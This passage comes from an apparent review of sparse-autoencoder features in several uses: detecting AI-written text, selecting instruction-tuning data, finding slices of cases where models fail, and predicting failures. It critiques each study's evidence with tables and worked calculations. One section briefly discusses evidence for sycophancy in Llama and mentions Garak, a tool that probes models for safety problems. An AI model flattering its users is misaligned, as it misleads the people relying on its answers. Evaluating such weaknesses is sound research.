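| Style and grammar counts | 81.9 | 80.1 | 77.7 | 77.5 |

The retrained model was best on familiar texts, but the adapted features were better on all three new sets. This is good evidence that a detector people can inspect doesn't have to be less accurate on new data. It's weaker evidence that features are better than probes, because the main comparison doesn't include a linear probe on the ordinary model's activations. Leaving the model unchanged may be why the features did better on new texts, and such a probe would leave it unchanged too. Dugan and colleagues present interpretability,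 rather than accuracy, as the main benefit.

Inspection did reveal problems. Every trained detector was almost perfect on a set of academic peer reviews, possibly because GPT-4o formatted its reviews distinctively. One feature, for double colons after bold headings, fired in 54,293 reviews written by GPT-4o and 11 written by people. A detector that relies on such a habit could fail if the formatting changes.

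As a check on the explanations, a language model rewrote texts to remove one feature at a time. The change in the detector's score correlated with the feature's stated importance at 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews, but at 0.36 to 0.62 for general text. In an informal check, about half of the feature labels described their features almost exactly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

### Do newer autoencoders close the gap?

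Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a newer design that beats other autoencoders on SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks, but only marginally outperforms them on the 113 datasets. Progress on SAEBench may therefore be a poor guide to progress on a wider range of tasks.

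An autoencoder also doesn't have to learn much for classifiers using a few of its features to score well. When Korznikov and colleagues let classifiers use five features per concept, their partly random autoencoders scored within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones.

The concepts in these tasks may not correspond to anything an autoencoder ought to find. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. The probes had over a million labelled samples, far more than most users would have, but the result shows that autoencoders can fall short even when the right features exist.

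### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose reconciling the disappointing results with the successes by separating detection and steering from discovery. In detection and steering, the user starts with a concept, while in discovery the user starts with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and looks for the concept that answers it. They argue that features may be worse than simpler methods for detection and steering but are especially useful for discovery, because a dictionary supplies a long list of candidate concepts that nobody had to think of. The answer can be a familiar idea, such as surprise, as long as the user didn't know it was the answer.

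A feature can also be less reliable and still be useful for discovery. Suppose a concept occurs in 30% of popular headlines and 10% of the others, and a feature never fires without it but has a recall of only 20%. The feature fires on 6% of the popular headlines and 2% of the others. It misses four out of five headlines that contain the concept but still shows the three-to-one difference, provided that recall is the same in both groups and there are enough headlines to rule out chance. Once the user has read the feature's label, a language model can check every headline for the concept directly and find the true rates of 30% and 10%.

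This check catches false leads but not leads that a search of the features misses. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives an example from a model trained on particle physics data. A linear probe predicted errors in the model's estimate of a particle's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single feature passed the researchers' tests for the same task. Searching the features one at a time would therefore have missed the information that the probe used.

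Peng and colleagues accept that the division isn't strict, and they cite some positive results with known concepts. The text detector of Dugan and colleagues falls on both sides, because the target was known but the signs of AI writing were not. Movva also led one of the discovery studies that Peng and colleagues count as a success. In that study, hypotheses from features were statistically significant more often than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and people rated them as more helpful.

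If feature-based classifiers consistently beat equally well-tuned probes across many datasets, with access to the same tokens and labels, there would be little left to reconcile, but features could still be good for discovery. To test the claim about discovery separately, one team could search a dataset with a dictionary while another used a language model and ordinary text embeddings, with the same budget and no hints about what to find. Independent researchers would check each team's findings on new data and count the ones that held up. If the team without the dictionary regularly found as many true and unexpected concepts, Peng and colleagues would be wrong about where features have an advantage.

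## Do features choose better training data?

Instruction tuning trains a language model on example instructions with good responses. Collections of such examples have grown so large that developers want to train on only a small part of them. Researchers have used features to choose that subset in three ways. They pick examples that together cover as many different features as possible, that match the features of a target task such as school mathematics, or that strongly activate the dataset's most prominent features. They test each method by training a model on the chosen subset and comparing its performance with that of models trained on equally large subsets chosen by simpler methods.

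### Two rules for covering many features

Yang and colleagues have two rules, both of which start with the longest instructions. Suppose examples A, B and C come in order of length, with features {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. The greedy rule takes A, skips B because it adds no new feature, and takes C for feature 4. The similarity rule takes an example if

$$\frac{|R \cap E|}{|R|} < 0.8$$

where $R$ is the set of features recorded so far and $E$ the set of the example's features. B contains two of the three recorded features, so this rule takes B as well, and then C.

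The similarity rule divides an example's overlap with the record by the size of the record, so it weakens as the record grows. Once the record holds 1,000 features, an example with 100 can overlap with at most 10% of it. After the first few examples, the published rule can hardly reject anything, so it should choose almost the same subset as taking the longest instructions.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on subsets of Alpaca and tested it with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword at least three times. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the response followed every instruction under strict marking. The embedding filter skips examples whose embeddings are too similar to that of an example already chosen, and #InsTag chooses examples that add new topic tags, which a language model writes.

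| Selection method | 1,000 examples | 3,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy feature rule | 26.80 | 29.76 | 26.99 |
| Similarity feature rule | 23.48 | 28.84 | 29.02 |
| Embedding filter | 21.63 | 23.11 | 27.17 |
| #InsTag | 20.70 | 22.37 | Ran out of new tags |
| Longest instructions | 18.30 | 30.31 | 27.36 |
| Longest responses | 19.41 | 21.81 | 21.99 |

With 1,000 examples, the greedy rule beat its best rival by about five points, though training on all 52,000 examples gave 36.23. With 3,000 examples, choosing the longest instructions did slightly better than either feature rule. The columns aren't fully comparable, because the models trained on each example 15 times in the first two columns and five times in the third. The 5,000-example models therefore had less training than the 3,000-example ones, which may be why the greedy rule's score fell.

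### How much of this is length?

Length and feature count have a correlation of 0.92, so any rule that rewards new features also tends to reward length. Both rules also sort the instructions by length before using the features. Comparing them with simply taking the longest instructions therefore shows what the features add. For the greedy rule on Alpaca, the features raised the score by 8.5 points with 1,000 examples and lowered it by about half a point with 3,000 and 5,000. On WizardLM, a collection of 70,000 more complex instructions, they raised it by 1.3, 6.5 and 0.4 points at the same three sizes. The gain is substantial in two of the six cases, with no obvious pattern.

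If the similarity rule picks nearly the same examples as the longest-instruction method, the two should score about the same, but with 1,000 Alpaca examples they are five points apart. Either the code differs from the published rule, or two nearly identical training sets can produce scores that far apart. The second explanation would make the greedy rule's five-point lead meaningless. The first is somewhat more likely, because on Gemma-2-9B the similarity rule beat the longest-instruction method at all three sizes, by 2.5 to 4.8 points.

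There are other reasons to expect noise in these scores. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score of 25% has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of prompts alone. Yang and colleagues give two scores, 26.80 and 24.21, for what appears to be the same model, and report no repeated runs. On Llama-2-7B with 1,000 examples, choosing the longest responses beat both feature rules.

The paper's strongest result comes from AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares responses with those of a reference model. After training on 5,000 WizardLM examples chosen by the greedy rule, Llama-2-13B had a length-adjusted win rate of 22.8%, against 9.6% for the embedding filter and 6.1% for #InsTag. The gap between the greedy rule and #InsTag is very large given their similar IFEval scores of 31.98 and 32.72. The AlpacaEval comparison leaves out the longest-instruction method, so we can't tell whether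 the gain comes from the features or from sorting by instruction length.

Yang and colleagues didn't compare their rules with a random subset either. This omission is serious because elaborate selection methods often do no better than random selection.

### Coverage with quality scores and length limits

Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, did include random subsets, and they controlled length directly. They chose 50,000 conversations from the 939,000 in the Tulu 3 training data. Qwen3-8B turned each conversation into a single vector, and they trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on these vectors. Leaving out some weights, their method looks for a subset $S$ with a high value of

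$$F(S) = \sum_f \Big( \sum_{i \in S} q_i\, z_{if} \Big)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

Here $z_{if}$ is the activation of feature $f$ on conversation $i$, and $q_i$ is the conversation's quality weight, which comes from a separate scoring model. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first conversation that contributes 1 to a feature's total raises the score by 1. Once the total is 4, another such conversation adds only $\sqrt{5} - 2 \approx 0.24$. Repeated features therefore count less each time, whereas the greedy rule gives them no credit after the first.

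Narrow features also contribute to broader ones. If a broad feature fires on 80 of the 100 conversations where a narrow one fires, the method treats the broad feature as a likely parent of the narrow one. Feature absorption would hide some of these links. Finally, the method groups conversations by length and limits how many it takes from each group.

The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks, with chat tests and other benchmarks weighted equally. MIG, the strongest competing method overall, combines quality scores with topic tags from a language model.

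| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 50,000 | 43.33 | 55.54 | 57.33 |
| MIG, 50,000 | 45.32 | 57.39 | 60.63 |
| H-MSAE, 50,000 | 46.31 | 58.18 | 61.61 |
| All 939,000 | 44.68 | 57.15 | 56.51 |

H-MSAE's lead over MIG was small but persisted when training was repeated. Averaged over three seeds, it was between 0.62 and 1.56 points on the three Qwen models and Mistral-7B. On Qwen3-8B, the lead came entirely from the chat tests, and MIG scored higher on the other benchmarks (81.38 against 80.26).

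The gap to random selection in the last column is probably too large, because something seems to have gone wrong in the random subset's run. That model scored 66.74 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while every other Qwen3-8B model scored between 77 and 79. On the smaller models, the gaps to random selection were 3.0 and 2.6 points.

Features account for only part of that gap. In a separate experiment on the smallest model, the full method scored 46.79. It scored 45.35 without quality scores, 45.70 without length limits, and 45.07 without either. Removing just one of these additions lowers the score by about as much as the method's whole lead over MIG. A comparison with a random subset drawn under the same length limits would show more clearly what the features contribute.

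Variety may also be a smaller part of the benefit than the method's design suggests. Cui and colleagues measured how many directions the chosen conversations' embeddings spread across. Their method scored 158.15, the random subset 156.07 and MIG 149.13. A random sample of 50,000 is already about as varied as the pool it comes from. The features seem useful mainly because they let the method favour high-quality conversations without the loss of variety seen with MIG.

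Selecting data with features also saves time. H-MSAE took seven hours and 22 minutes, while MIG took 36 hours and 34 minutes because a language model had to tag every conversation. Training H-MSAE's autoencoder and encoding the pool took just over five minutes, and nearly all the remaining time went to computing embeddings and quality scores.

### Matching a target task

Someone who wants a model to be good at one task can look for training examples that resemble it. Ma, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations*, call their method MONA. They pass both the pool and a few examples of the task (between 9 and 285) through Llama-3-8B, encode every token with a public autoencoder, and average each feature over the tokens. Averaging again over the task's examples gives a profile $t$ of the task. They then compare it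 with each candidate's features $z$:

$$J(z, t) = \frac{\sum_f \min(z_f, t_f)}{\sum_f \max(z_f, t_f)}$$

If the profile is (2, 1, 0), a candidate with (1, 1, 0) scores 2/3. A candidate with (2, 1, 5) matches the profile exactly on the first two features but scores 3/8, because most of its activation is on the third feature, which is zero in the profile. The method keeps the candidates with the highest scores.

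Pooling matters here too, because summing over tokens instead of averaging would give a text with the same content as the profile but twice its length the values (4, 2, 0) and a score of 1/2 instead of 1. When Ma and colleagues tried sums, the method selected examples about as long as the task's own. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 64.06% with sums and 67.93% with averages.

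They selected 5% of OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of a million examples, separately for each of five tasks. The table gives average scores after training. BM25 is a standard search formula based on shared words, BGE is a text-embedding model, and LESS uses gradients to estimate how much training on each example would reduce the model's loss on the task.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B | Llama 2 13B |
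|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.68 | 22.74 | 36.69 |
| Random 5% | 52.69 | 26.26 | 41.72 |
| Shared words (BM25) | 54.46 | 31.99 | 46.18 |
| Text embeddings (BGE) | 54.66 | 31.83 | 45.78 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 54.70 | 30.57 | 42.65 |
| Features (MONA) | 55.75 | 32.42 | 46.65 |
| All of it | 54.23 | 32.62 | 45.64 |

MONA beats random selection by three to six points. BM25, which matches shared words and needs no neural network, does nearly as well, so most of the benefit comes from matching the task at all. Matching features instead of words adds 1.29, 0.43 and 0.47 points. Ma and colleagues averaged random selection over three seeds but don't report repeated runs for MONA, so the two smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The difference was also small in a test on 122 physics questions, where MONA retrieved the relevant knowledge for three more questions than BGE (81.15% against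 78.69%).

Features did better on a second pool of 270,000 examples with three tasks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.55 without this training, 66.08 after training on a random 5% of the pool, and 67.20 after training on the 5% that MONA selected. All seven rival methods did worse than random selection. When Ma and colleagues selected 10% instead of 5%, MONA's lead over random selection shrank from 1.1 points to 0.3.

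Length doesn't explain the largest gains. MONA's examples were longer than average for four of the five OpenHermes tasks, but they were shorter for GSM8K, where MONA beat random selection by nine points on Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the examples least similar to GSM8K gave 33.06% accuracy, compared with 58.65% for random data, so the similarity score measures something relevant to the task.

### Choosing data by one tested feature

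Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Insight to Action*, choose training data for a task using features that affect the model's performance on it. They start with features that fire on most of the task's examples at a fixed position, such as the prompt's last token. They then double each feature's contribution while the model runs and measure the change in the model's score on the task. Doubling one feature's contribution raised the mathematics accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B by 12 points. Finally, they rank the data pool by the activation of the best feature and train the base version of the model on the top half.

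For mathematics, they used GSM8K to find the feature, selected examples from 93,700 other problems with solutions, and tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. Each score is the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts. The rival methods choose examples by loss, difficulty or diversity.

| Model | Feature, half | Random, half | Best rival, half | All data |
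|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.8 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 40.8 | 37.2 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 60.8 |

Shi and colleagues highlight a 17.4% relative improvement over training on all the data. This was for Gemma-2-2B, where the difference was 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems. They also tested summarisation and translation, and the feature method came first in all nine combinations of model and task. This consistency is some evidence for the method, although the other eight gains over the full data were between 0.2% and 3.4%.

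The feature method has an advantage in this comparison because it is the only method that uses examples of the target task. The table by Ma and colleagues suggests that even a word search gains a lot from such examples, so BM25 with GSM8K problems as its query would be a fairer baseline.

It is also unclear what the chosen feature represents. When Shi and colleagues amplified it, the model used words like "answer" and "final" more often. Selecting data for it might teach a base model to finish with a clearly stated answer as much as it teaches mathematics. Three different mathematics datasets all led to the same feature, so the choice was at least stable. The score was more sensitive to the number of features used. Ranking by the best three gave 37.2, but adding two more lowered the score to 31.8, barely above random selection.

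### Favouring prominent features

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, use no target task. They look for a dataset's most prominent features, on the theory that a few examples which express them strongly can stand in for the rest. Their measure of a feature's importance is

$$\frac{\mu_f\, \lVert d_f \rVert}{H_f}$$

where $\mu_f$ is its mean activation over the dataset, $d_f$ its decoder direction, and $H_f$ the entropy of its nonzero activations, which is lower when the feature fires with a steadier strength. They keep the top four features and add a fifth at random for variety. Then they train on the 100 examples with the highest average activation of these five at the last token. To rule out an advantage from long texts, they fixed the length of every example at 256 tokens.

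They compared this with two other selection methods. GRAPE favors examples to which the model already assigns high probability, and S2L uses how a smaller model's loss changes during training. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates and average scores on standard benchmarks, all averaged over three seeds.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B, benchmarks | Qwen3 8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3 8B, benchmarks |
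|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 100 | 0.00 | 24.13 | 12.00 | 40.80 |
| GRAPE, 100 | 0.28 | 23.85 | 15.60 | 41.10 |
| S2L, 100 | 0.55 | 23.99 | 14.77 | 41.07 |
| Features, 100 | 0.95 | 23.70 | 13.66 | 41.17 |
| All data | 0.31 | 26.85 | 12.16 | 42.58 |

On AlpacaEval, the feature method came first with Llama, but this is weak evidence, because a win rate of 0.95% on 300 prompts is about three wins. With Qwen, it came last of the three selection methods, though it did modestly better than random selection. Training Qwen on 100 random examples worked about as well as training it on the full dataset, so selection methods can explain little of its score on this test.

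Swift and Psounis also tested the parts of their method on a smaller model. Removing the random fifth feature, removing the entropy term, and averaging over tokens each lowered the win rate from 2.24% to 1.96%. The random baseline scored 1.45%. That drop of 0.28 points is less than one prompt in 300, which is too small to show which parts matter.

### Does it matter what the features mean?

The top four features in *Follow the Features* were the same for both datasets. One is labeled "possessive 's", two concern numbers near quotation marks, and the fourth has no label. Swift and Psounis could find example activations for only one of the four, and those didn't fit its label very well. Qwen's improvement probably didn't come from selecting important concepts. A feature with a high mean activation may simply fire on almost any English text.

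The coverage rules don't use labels, and they don't seem to need a particular autoencoder either. When Yang and colleagues replaced their own autoencoder with one from Gemma Scope, the greedy rule's score went from 24.21 to 23.66 with 1,000 Alpaca examples, and from 29.76 to 31.61 with 3,000. This fits the earlier expectation that a second autoencoder could do equally well.

Ma and colleagues argue that features work because they capture how the model itself processes an example. But they always selected data with Llama-3-8B, and the method also helped OLMo 7B, a model from another developer. For OLMo, the features can only have worked as a description of the text.

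They tested whether any sparse description would work. At the same layer, they kept the 192 largest neuron activations per token, the same number as for features, and used those to select data. On the second pool, selecting by neurons averaged 65.95, compared with 67.20 for features and 66.08 for random selection. So sparsity alone wasn't enough, though the evidence is one comparison with a gap of 1.25 points. Selecting by the model's full activation vectors averaged 65.19, but that version also used a different similarity measure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder.

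When Shi and colleagues started from randomly drawn features instead of frequent ones, the mathematics score fell to 29.2, the same as random data, and the other two tasks also ended up close to random data. But a randomly drawn feature will be zero on nearly every example at the chosen token, so it can't be used to rank them. A more useful comparison is the version that summed all the frequent features without testing their effects. It scored 33.0 on mathematics, between random data and the full method, but did worse than random data on summarisation. For mathematics at least, it seems to help to know what a feature does to the model, which is different from knowing its label.

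An autoencoder with a frozen random encoder, like the one Korznikov and colleagues built, would be a better control. Its features are equally sparse but not learned from the data. If MONA or H-MSAE worked as well with such an encoder, the learned features would not be improving the selection.

All of this work concerns instruction tuning. Ma and colleagues say they haven't tried their method on pretraining data or on images with text, and Yang and colleagues leave preference data, which records which of two responses people prefer, for later. Features could also guide the writing of new examples to fill gaps, but the closest test here didn't use them that way. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples that GPT-4o had written by a standard recipe, and the model scored 46.99 on multilingual questions, compared with 71.26 before any tuning and 72.60 after tuning on MONA's selection.

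None of these experiments had a person choose data by reading feature labels, so the good results from automatic methods are little evidence of how well that more demanding approach would work.

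## Do features find the cases on which a model fails?

Finding a model's weaknesses, unlike selecting varied training data, requires knowing what the features mean, because a developer can't fix the failed cases without knowing what they have in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The models learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes used in treatment, and often made mistakes on X-rays without one. Nobody can calculate the models' accuracy on X-rays without a drain unless someone has recorded which X-rays show one.

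Slice discovery is the search for groups of examples on which a model often fails, when nobody has labelled those groups. It starts with a trained model and a set of examples whose correct answers are known. A useful slice needs both low accuracy and a shared property that a person can recognise. The set of all the model's errors has zero accuracy, but a developer can't act on it without knowing what the errors have in common.

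### Clustering embeddings

The older approach turns each example into an embedding, groups similar embeddings, and then describes what each group contains. Domino does this with CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases in the same space. Domino fits a statistical model in which each group has its own typical embeddings, correct answers and predictions, so a group tends to contain similar images with the same kind of mistake. To name a group, it subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class from the group's average embedding and finds the phrase closest to the difference.

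Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they had built, each with a known weak slice. They fitted the groups on one set of examples and scored them on another. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

In one of their comparisons, which used trained image classifiers, clustering the classifier's own activations did much worse than clustering embeddings from general-purpose models. Among the ten examples ranked highest for a slice, the share that belonged to it was nearly 15 percentage points lower. A model that confuses two kinds of case may barely represent the difference between them, and then its own features can't separate them either. The gap was much smaller when the model had learned a misleading shortcut, probably because a model has to represent a shortcut to use it.

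Clusters can also be hard to understand. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, cite earlier work in which clustering methods produced descriptions such as "a photo of setup by banana". HiBug2 instead starts by having a multimodal language model propose properties that might cause errors, such as background clutter, and tag every image with them. It then looks for combinations of tags on which the model being tested has low accuracy. A sparse autoencoder also supplies a list of properties before anyone looks at the errors, but its list comes from training that isn't tailored to a particular task.

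### Scoring every feature on a benchmark

Competency Gaps, the method of Bohacek and colleagues, uses this list to look for two things: concepts that a benchmark neglects and concepts on which a model does badly. For the first, it adds up a feature's activation over all the questions and divides by the average total across features:

$$\text{coverage}_f = \frac{\sum_i s_{fi}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_g \sum_i s_{gi}}$$

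Here $s_{fi}$ is the mean activation of feature $f$ over the tokens of question $i$, and $K$ is the dictionary size. If three features have totals of 6, 2 and 1, the average is 3 and their coverage scores are 2, 0.67 and 0.33. For a group of benchmarks, the method averages these scores.

The second score is the activation-weighted accuracy introduced earlier. Suppose a feature has activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 on three questions, and the model gets the first wrong and the other two right:

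$$\frac{0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0 \times 1}{0.9 + 0.1 + 0} = 0.10$$

The score of 10% is far below the model's ordinary accuracy of 67%, but a single question carries 90% of the weight. A standard formula for the effective number of questions, $(\sum s)^2 / \sum s^2$, gives only 1.2. To judge whether a low score shows a serious weakness, the user also needs to know how many questions contributed to it.

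Bohacek and colleagues define a "model gap" as a feature whose average score is below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. Few real weaknesses are that severe, since guessing between two answers would give 50%. A feature scores that low only if nearly all of its activation falls on wrong answers in every benchmark where it fires. This can easily happen by chance if the feature fires on very few questions. If a model gets 60% of questions right, a feature that fires on three random questions has a 6.4% chance of firing only on wrong answers. That may be why the method found more than 8,000 gaps in Llama 3.1 8B. For three other models, the paper's examples sensibly include only features that fire on at least 50 questions across five or more benchmarks.

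### Football and other warning signs

The main experiment used ten benchmarks on factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. One of the ten features with the highest coverage was labelled "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams". These benchmarks are unlikely to be mostly about football. The feature may fire on something that its label leaves out, or it may have large activations. The coverage score compares raw activations, so a feature with a typical strength of 10 gets ten times the coverage of one with a typical strength of 1, even if both fire on the same questions. Dividing each feature's total by its usual strength on ordinary text would remove this effect.

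Most features also have little to do with any particular benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues had a language model read 45,199 labels from the Llama dictionary and judge whether each concept would plausibly help or hurt accuracy on each benchmark. The share judged relevant ranged from 4.9% for WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, to 34.5% for Vectara, a test of factual accuracy in summaries. So when a benchmark doesn't cover a feature, that is usually not a flaw in the benchmark. Even when a relevant feature has no coverage, some questions may contain the concept, because absorption can keep the feature at zero on them.

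Low coverage can still help find topics that a benchmark lacks. The method gave "compilation" and "computer security" low coverage in SWE-Bench, a test of software repair, and none of the twelve projects behind that benchmark is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, pairs of features with almost no joint coverage suggested that the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis were missing. A keyword search and a manual review found no questions on either.

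### Does it recover known weaknesses?

Bohacek and colleagues validate the method by noting that it rediscovered known weaknesses, including sycophancy and trouble with dates and palindromes. But there are thousands of gaps to choose from, so some will probably match almost any known weakness.

The evidence for sycophancy is also indirect. In Llama, features about eagerness to help had some of the highest scores, and features such as "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests" had some of the lowest. But none of the ten benchmarks directly tests whether a model flatters its users. A low score means that Llama often gave wrong answers to questions on which the feature fired, not that it failed to reject requests it should have rejected.

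They also compared their method with two tools that test models directly. Garak sends prompts designed to expose safety problems, and AutoDetect uses language models to write and grade increasingly difficult questions. A language model matched features to each tool's categories. The table shows how many categories each approach marked as weak.

| Tool and model tested | Categories | Weak according to the tool | Weak according to both | Weak according to features |
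|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak, Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Garak, Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| AutoDetect, Llama 3.1 8B | 116 | 43 | 42 | 115 |

The features marked 115 of the 116 categories as weak, including 42 of AutoDetect's 43 weaknesses. Picking 115 categories at random would recover 42.6 of the 43 on average. The extra categories could be weaknesses that the tools missed, but the comparison provides no evidence that they are. A more informative test would rank the categories by score and check whether the 43 are near the bottom.

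A more direct test used Qwen3-4B, which had a low score on a feature labelled "Foreign languages, names". The feature came from a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. The researchers wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly in eight of the runs without names and three of the runs with them.

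This result doesn't depend on the feature being accurate, but it covers only one problem, and the difference between 8 out of 10 and 3 out of 10 has a p-value of about 0.07 (Fisher's exact test). The test also had no version with names such as John and Peter, so names in general could be the cause.

### How an impure slice hides a weakness

Take the earlier search that returned 300 true cases and 995 false ones. Suppose the model's accuracy is 50% on the true cases and 90% on everything else. The accuracy on the slice is

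$$\frac{300 \times 0.5 + 995 \times 0.9}{1{,}295} \approx 80.7\%$$

A weakness of 40 points now looks like one of about 9 points. In general, if the accuracy is $a$ on true cases and $b$ on all others, and the slice's precision is $P$, then

$$b - \text{measured accuracy} = P\,(b - a)$$

Here $P$ is 0.23, so less than a quarter of the weakness is visible. A user who ranks slices by accuracy might overlook this weakness in favour of a smaller one with a more precise feature.

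Raising the threshold helps if enough cases remain. With the stricter threshold from the earlier example, the slice has 200 true cases and about 100 false ones, its accuracy is 63.3%, and the visible gap grows to nearly 27 points. Weighting by activation, as Competency Gaps does, should help similarly.

A user can also estimate the slice's precision by reading a random sample of it, then divide the measured gap by that precision. With a precision of 0.23, a gap of 9.3 points becomes 40 again. This assumes that the false cases are no harder than the rest of the data, which may not hold if the feature fires on difficult near-misses. It's safer to have a person or a language model remove the false cases and then measure accuracy on the remaining ones.

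These figures come from a collection of 100,000 documents, while many benchmarks have about a thousand questions. On a benchmark of that size, the first search would return about 3 true cases and 10 false ones. The weakness would cause roughly one extra wrong answer, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

### Weak models or hard questions?

Even a pure slice with low accuracy may contain questions that are hard for every model, a problem Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had some of its lowest scores on features for boxed numerical answers and multi-digit numbers, which may simply mark the harder mathematics problems.

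Results from HiBug2 suggest that the problem is common, at least with images. Chen and colleagues took the tenth of slices on which each model did worst and compared them across models doing the same task. The overlap was 86% on average for four object detectors and 73% for models that locate people's joints, but only 31% for three image classifiers. For the first two tasks, most of the worst slices seem to reflect how hard the images are more than the weaknesses of a particular model.

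Comparing models on the same questions helps separate hard slices from weaknesses specific to one model. If a model gets 50% on a slice and similar models get 48%, the slice is hard, but if they get 80%, the model probably has a weakness of its own. BehaviorBox, a method for finding fine-grained differences in performance between language models, starts from such comparisons.

Bohacek and colleagues prefer features to ordinary text embeddings partly because features come from the model under test. But when they scored Llama with features from Gemma 2 2B, they found similar themes, though not the same individual concepts. Gemma's features can only describe the questions here, as in the data selection experiments with OLMo. Using another model's features makes the method easier to apply to models that have no dictionary, but finding similar themes this way weakens the argument for using the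 model's own features.

### Learning a slice from a few labels

A developer may have a few errors that seem to belong together and want to find the rest. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 answering that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it treats colder cities as more northern. A program could show a person another error, such as a wrong answer about whether Paris is north or south of Ulaanbaatar, and ask whether it fits the pattern. The program uses the person's answers as labels to train a classifier for the slice. Asking about the examples the classifier is least certain of usually reduces the number of labels needed.

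They tested this on toxic comments, using slices that people had already defined and Llama-3.1-8B as the reader model. Identity slices such as "female" and "christian" needed only a few hundred labels. The "disagree" slice, which is based on readers' reactions, was harder. The table gives the best test accuracy at deciding whether a comment belonged to the "disagree" slice. The support vector machine is a simple classifier that uses a flat boundary to separate comments inside the slice from those outside it.

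| Input | Classifier | Best accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Features | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |
| Raw embeddings | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |

Features helped the simple classifier, but raw embeddings gave the best result and needed the fewest labels. Zhang and colleagues note that the neural network required careful tuning, while the support vector machine required little or none. Features may therefore be a reasonable choice for someone who wants a method that needs little tuning.

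The differences are too small to say more than that. The table gives no margin of error, and each accuracy is the highest point on a curve of test results, which favours methods with more erratic curves. The embeddings and the features also came from different layers of the model. The experiment measured how well a classifier recognised a slice that people had already named. It didn't test whether features can reveal an unknown slice, or whether a toxicity classifier does badly on the "disagree" comments.

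### Predicting individual failures

Failure prediction means predicting whether the model is about to be wrong on a particular input, even if its failures have no property in common. A system that can do this could pass the likely failures to a person.

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) predict when CLIP will assign an image to the wrong class. They encode the image's parts with a dictionary of 49,152 features, average each feature over the image, keep the 300 largest values and pass them to a small neural network. They first train the autoencoder in the usual way, then train the network with the autoencoder fixed. Finally, they train both together on labelled successes and failures, which changes the features. The table gives AUROC as a percentage on three image collections. SSL and SuperMentor are existing methods that train a separate network on the images.

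| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | 77.6 | 68.2 | 64.6 |
| Features, without the final stage | 82.1 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| SSL | 87.1 | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| SuperMentor | 91.7 | 80.6 | 77.6 |
| Features, after all three stages | 93.9 | 85.6 | 81.4 |

Ordinary features beat raw embeddings by about five points but did worse than both existing methods. They came first only after the final stage, which also used a second sample of labelled images. So the result supports training a sparse layer to predict failures more strongly than it supports using an existing dictionary for this purpose. A fairer control would train an ordinary layer of the same size on the same labels.

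The failures included images that the researchers had blurred, corrupted or deliberately altered to fool CLIP. They made the test images by a similar process, so the scores might be lower on new kinds of damage. Even with this similarity, a threshold that flags 95% of positive cases on ImageNet also flags 64.6% of negative ones.

FailSAE also partly describes what changes when CLIP is wrong. Among the 1,000 features active on the most images, 703 were specific to a few classes when CLIP was right, compared with 586 when it misclassified an unaltered image. The others were ambiguous or related to style. This fits the idea that CLIP fails when it detects nothing distinctive in the image, but it doesn't show that the lack of class-specific features caused the errors.

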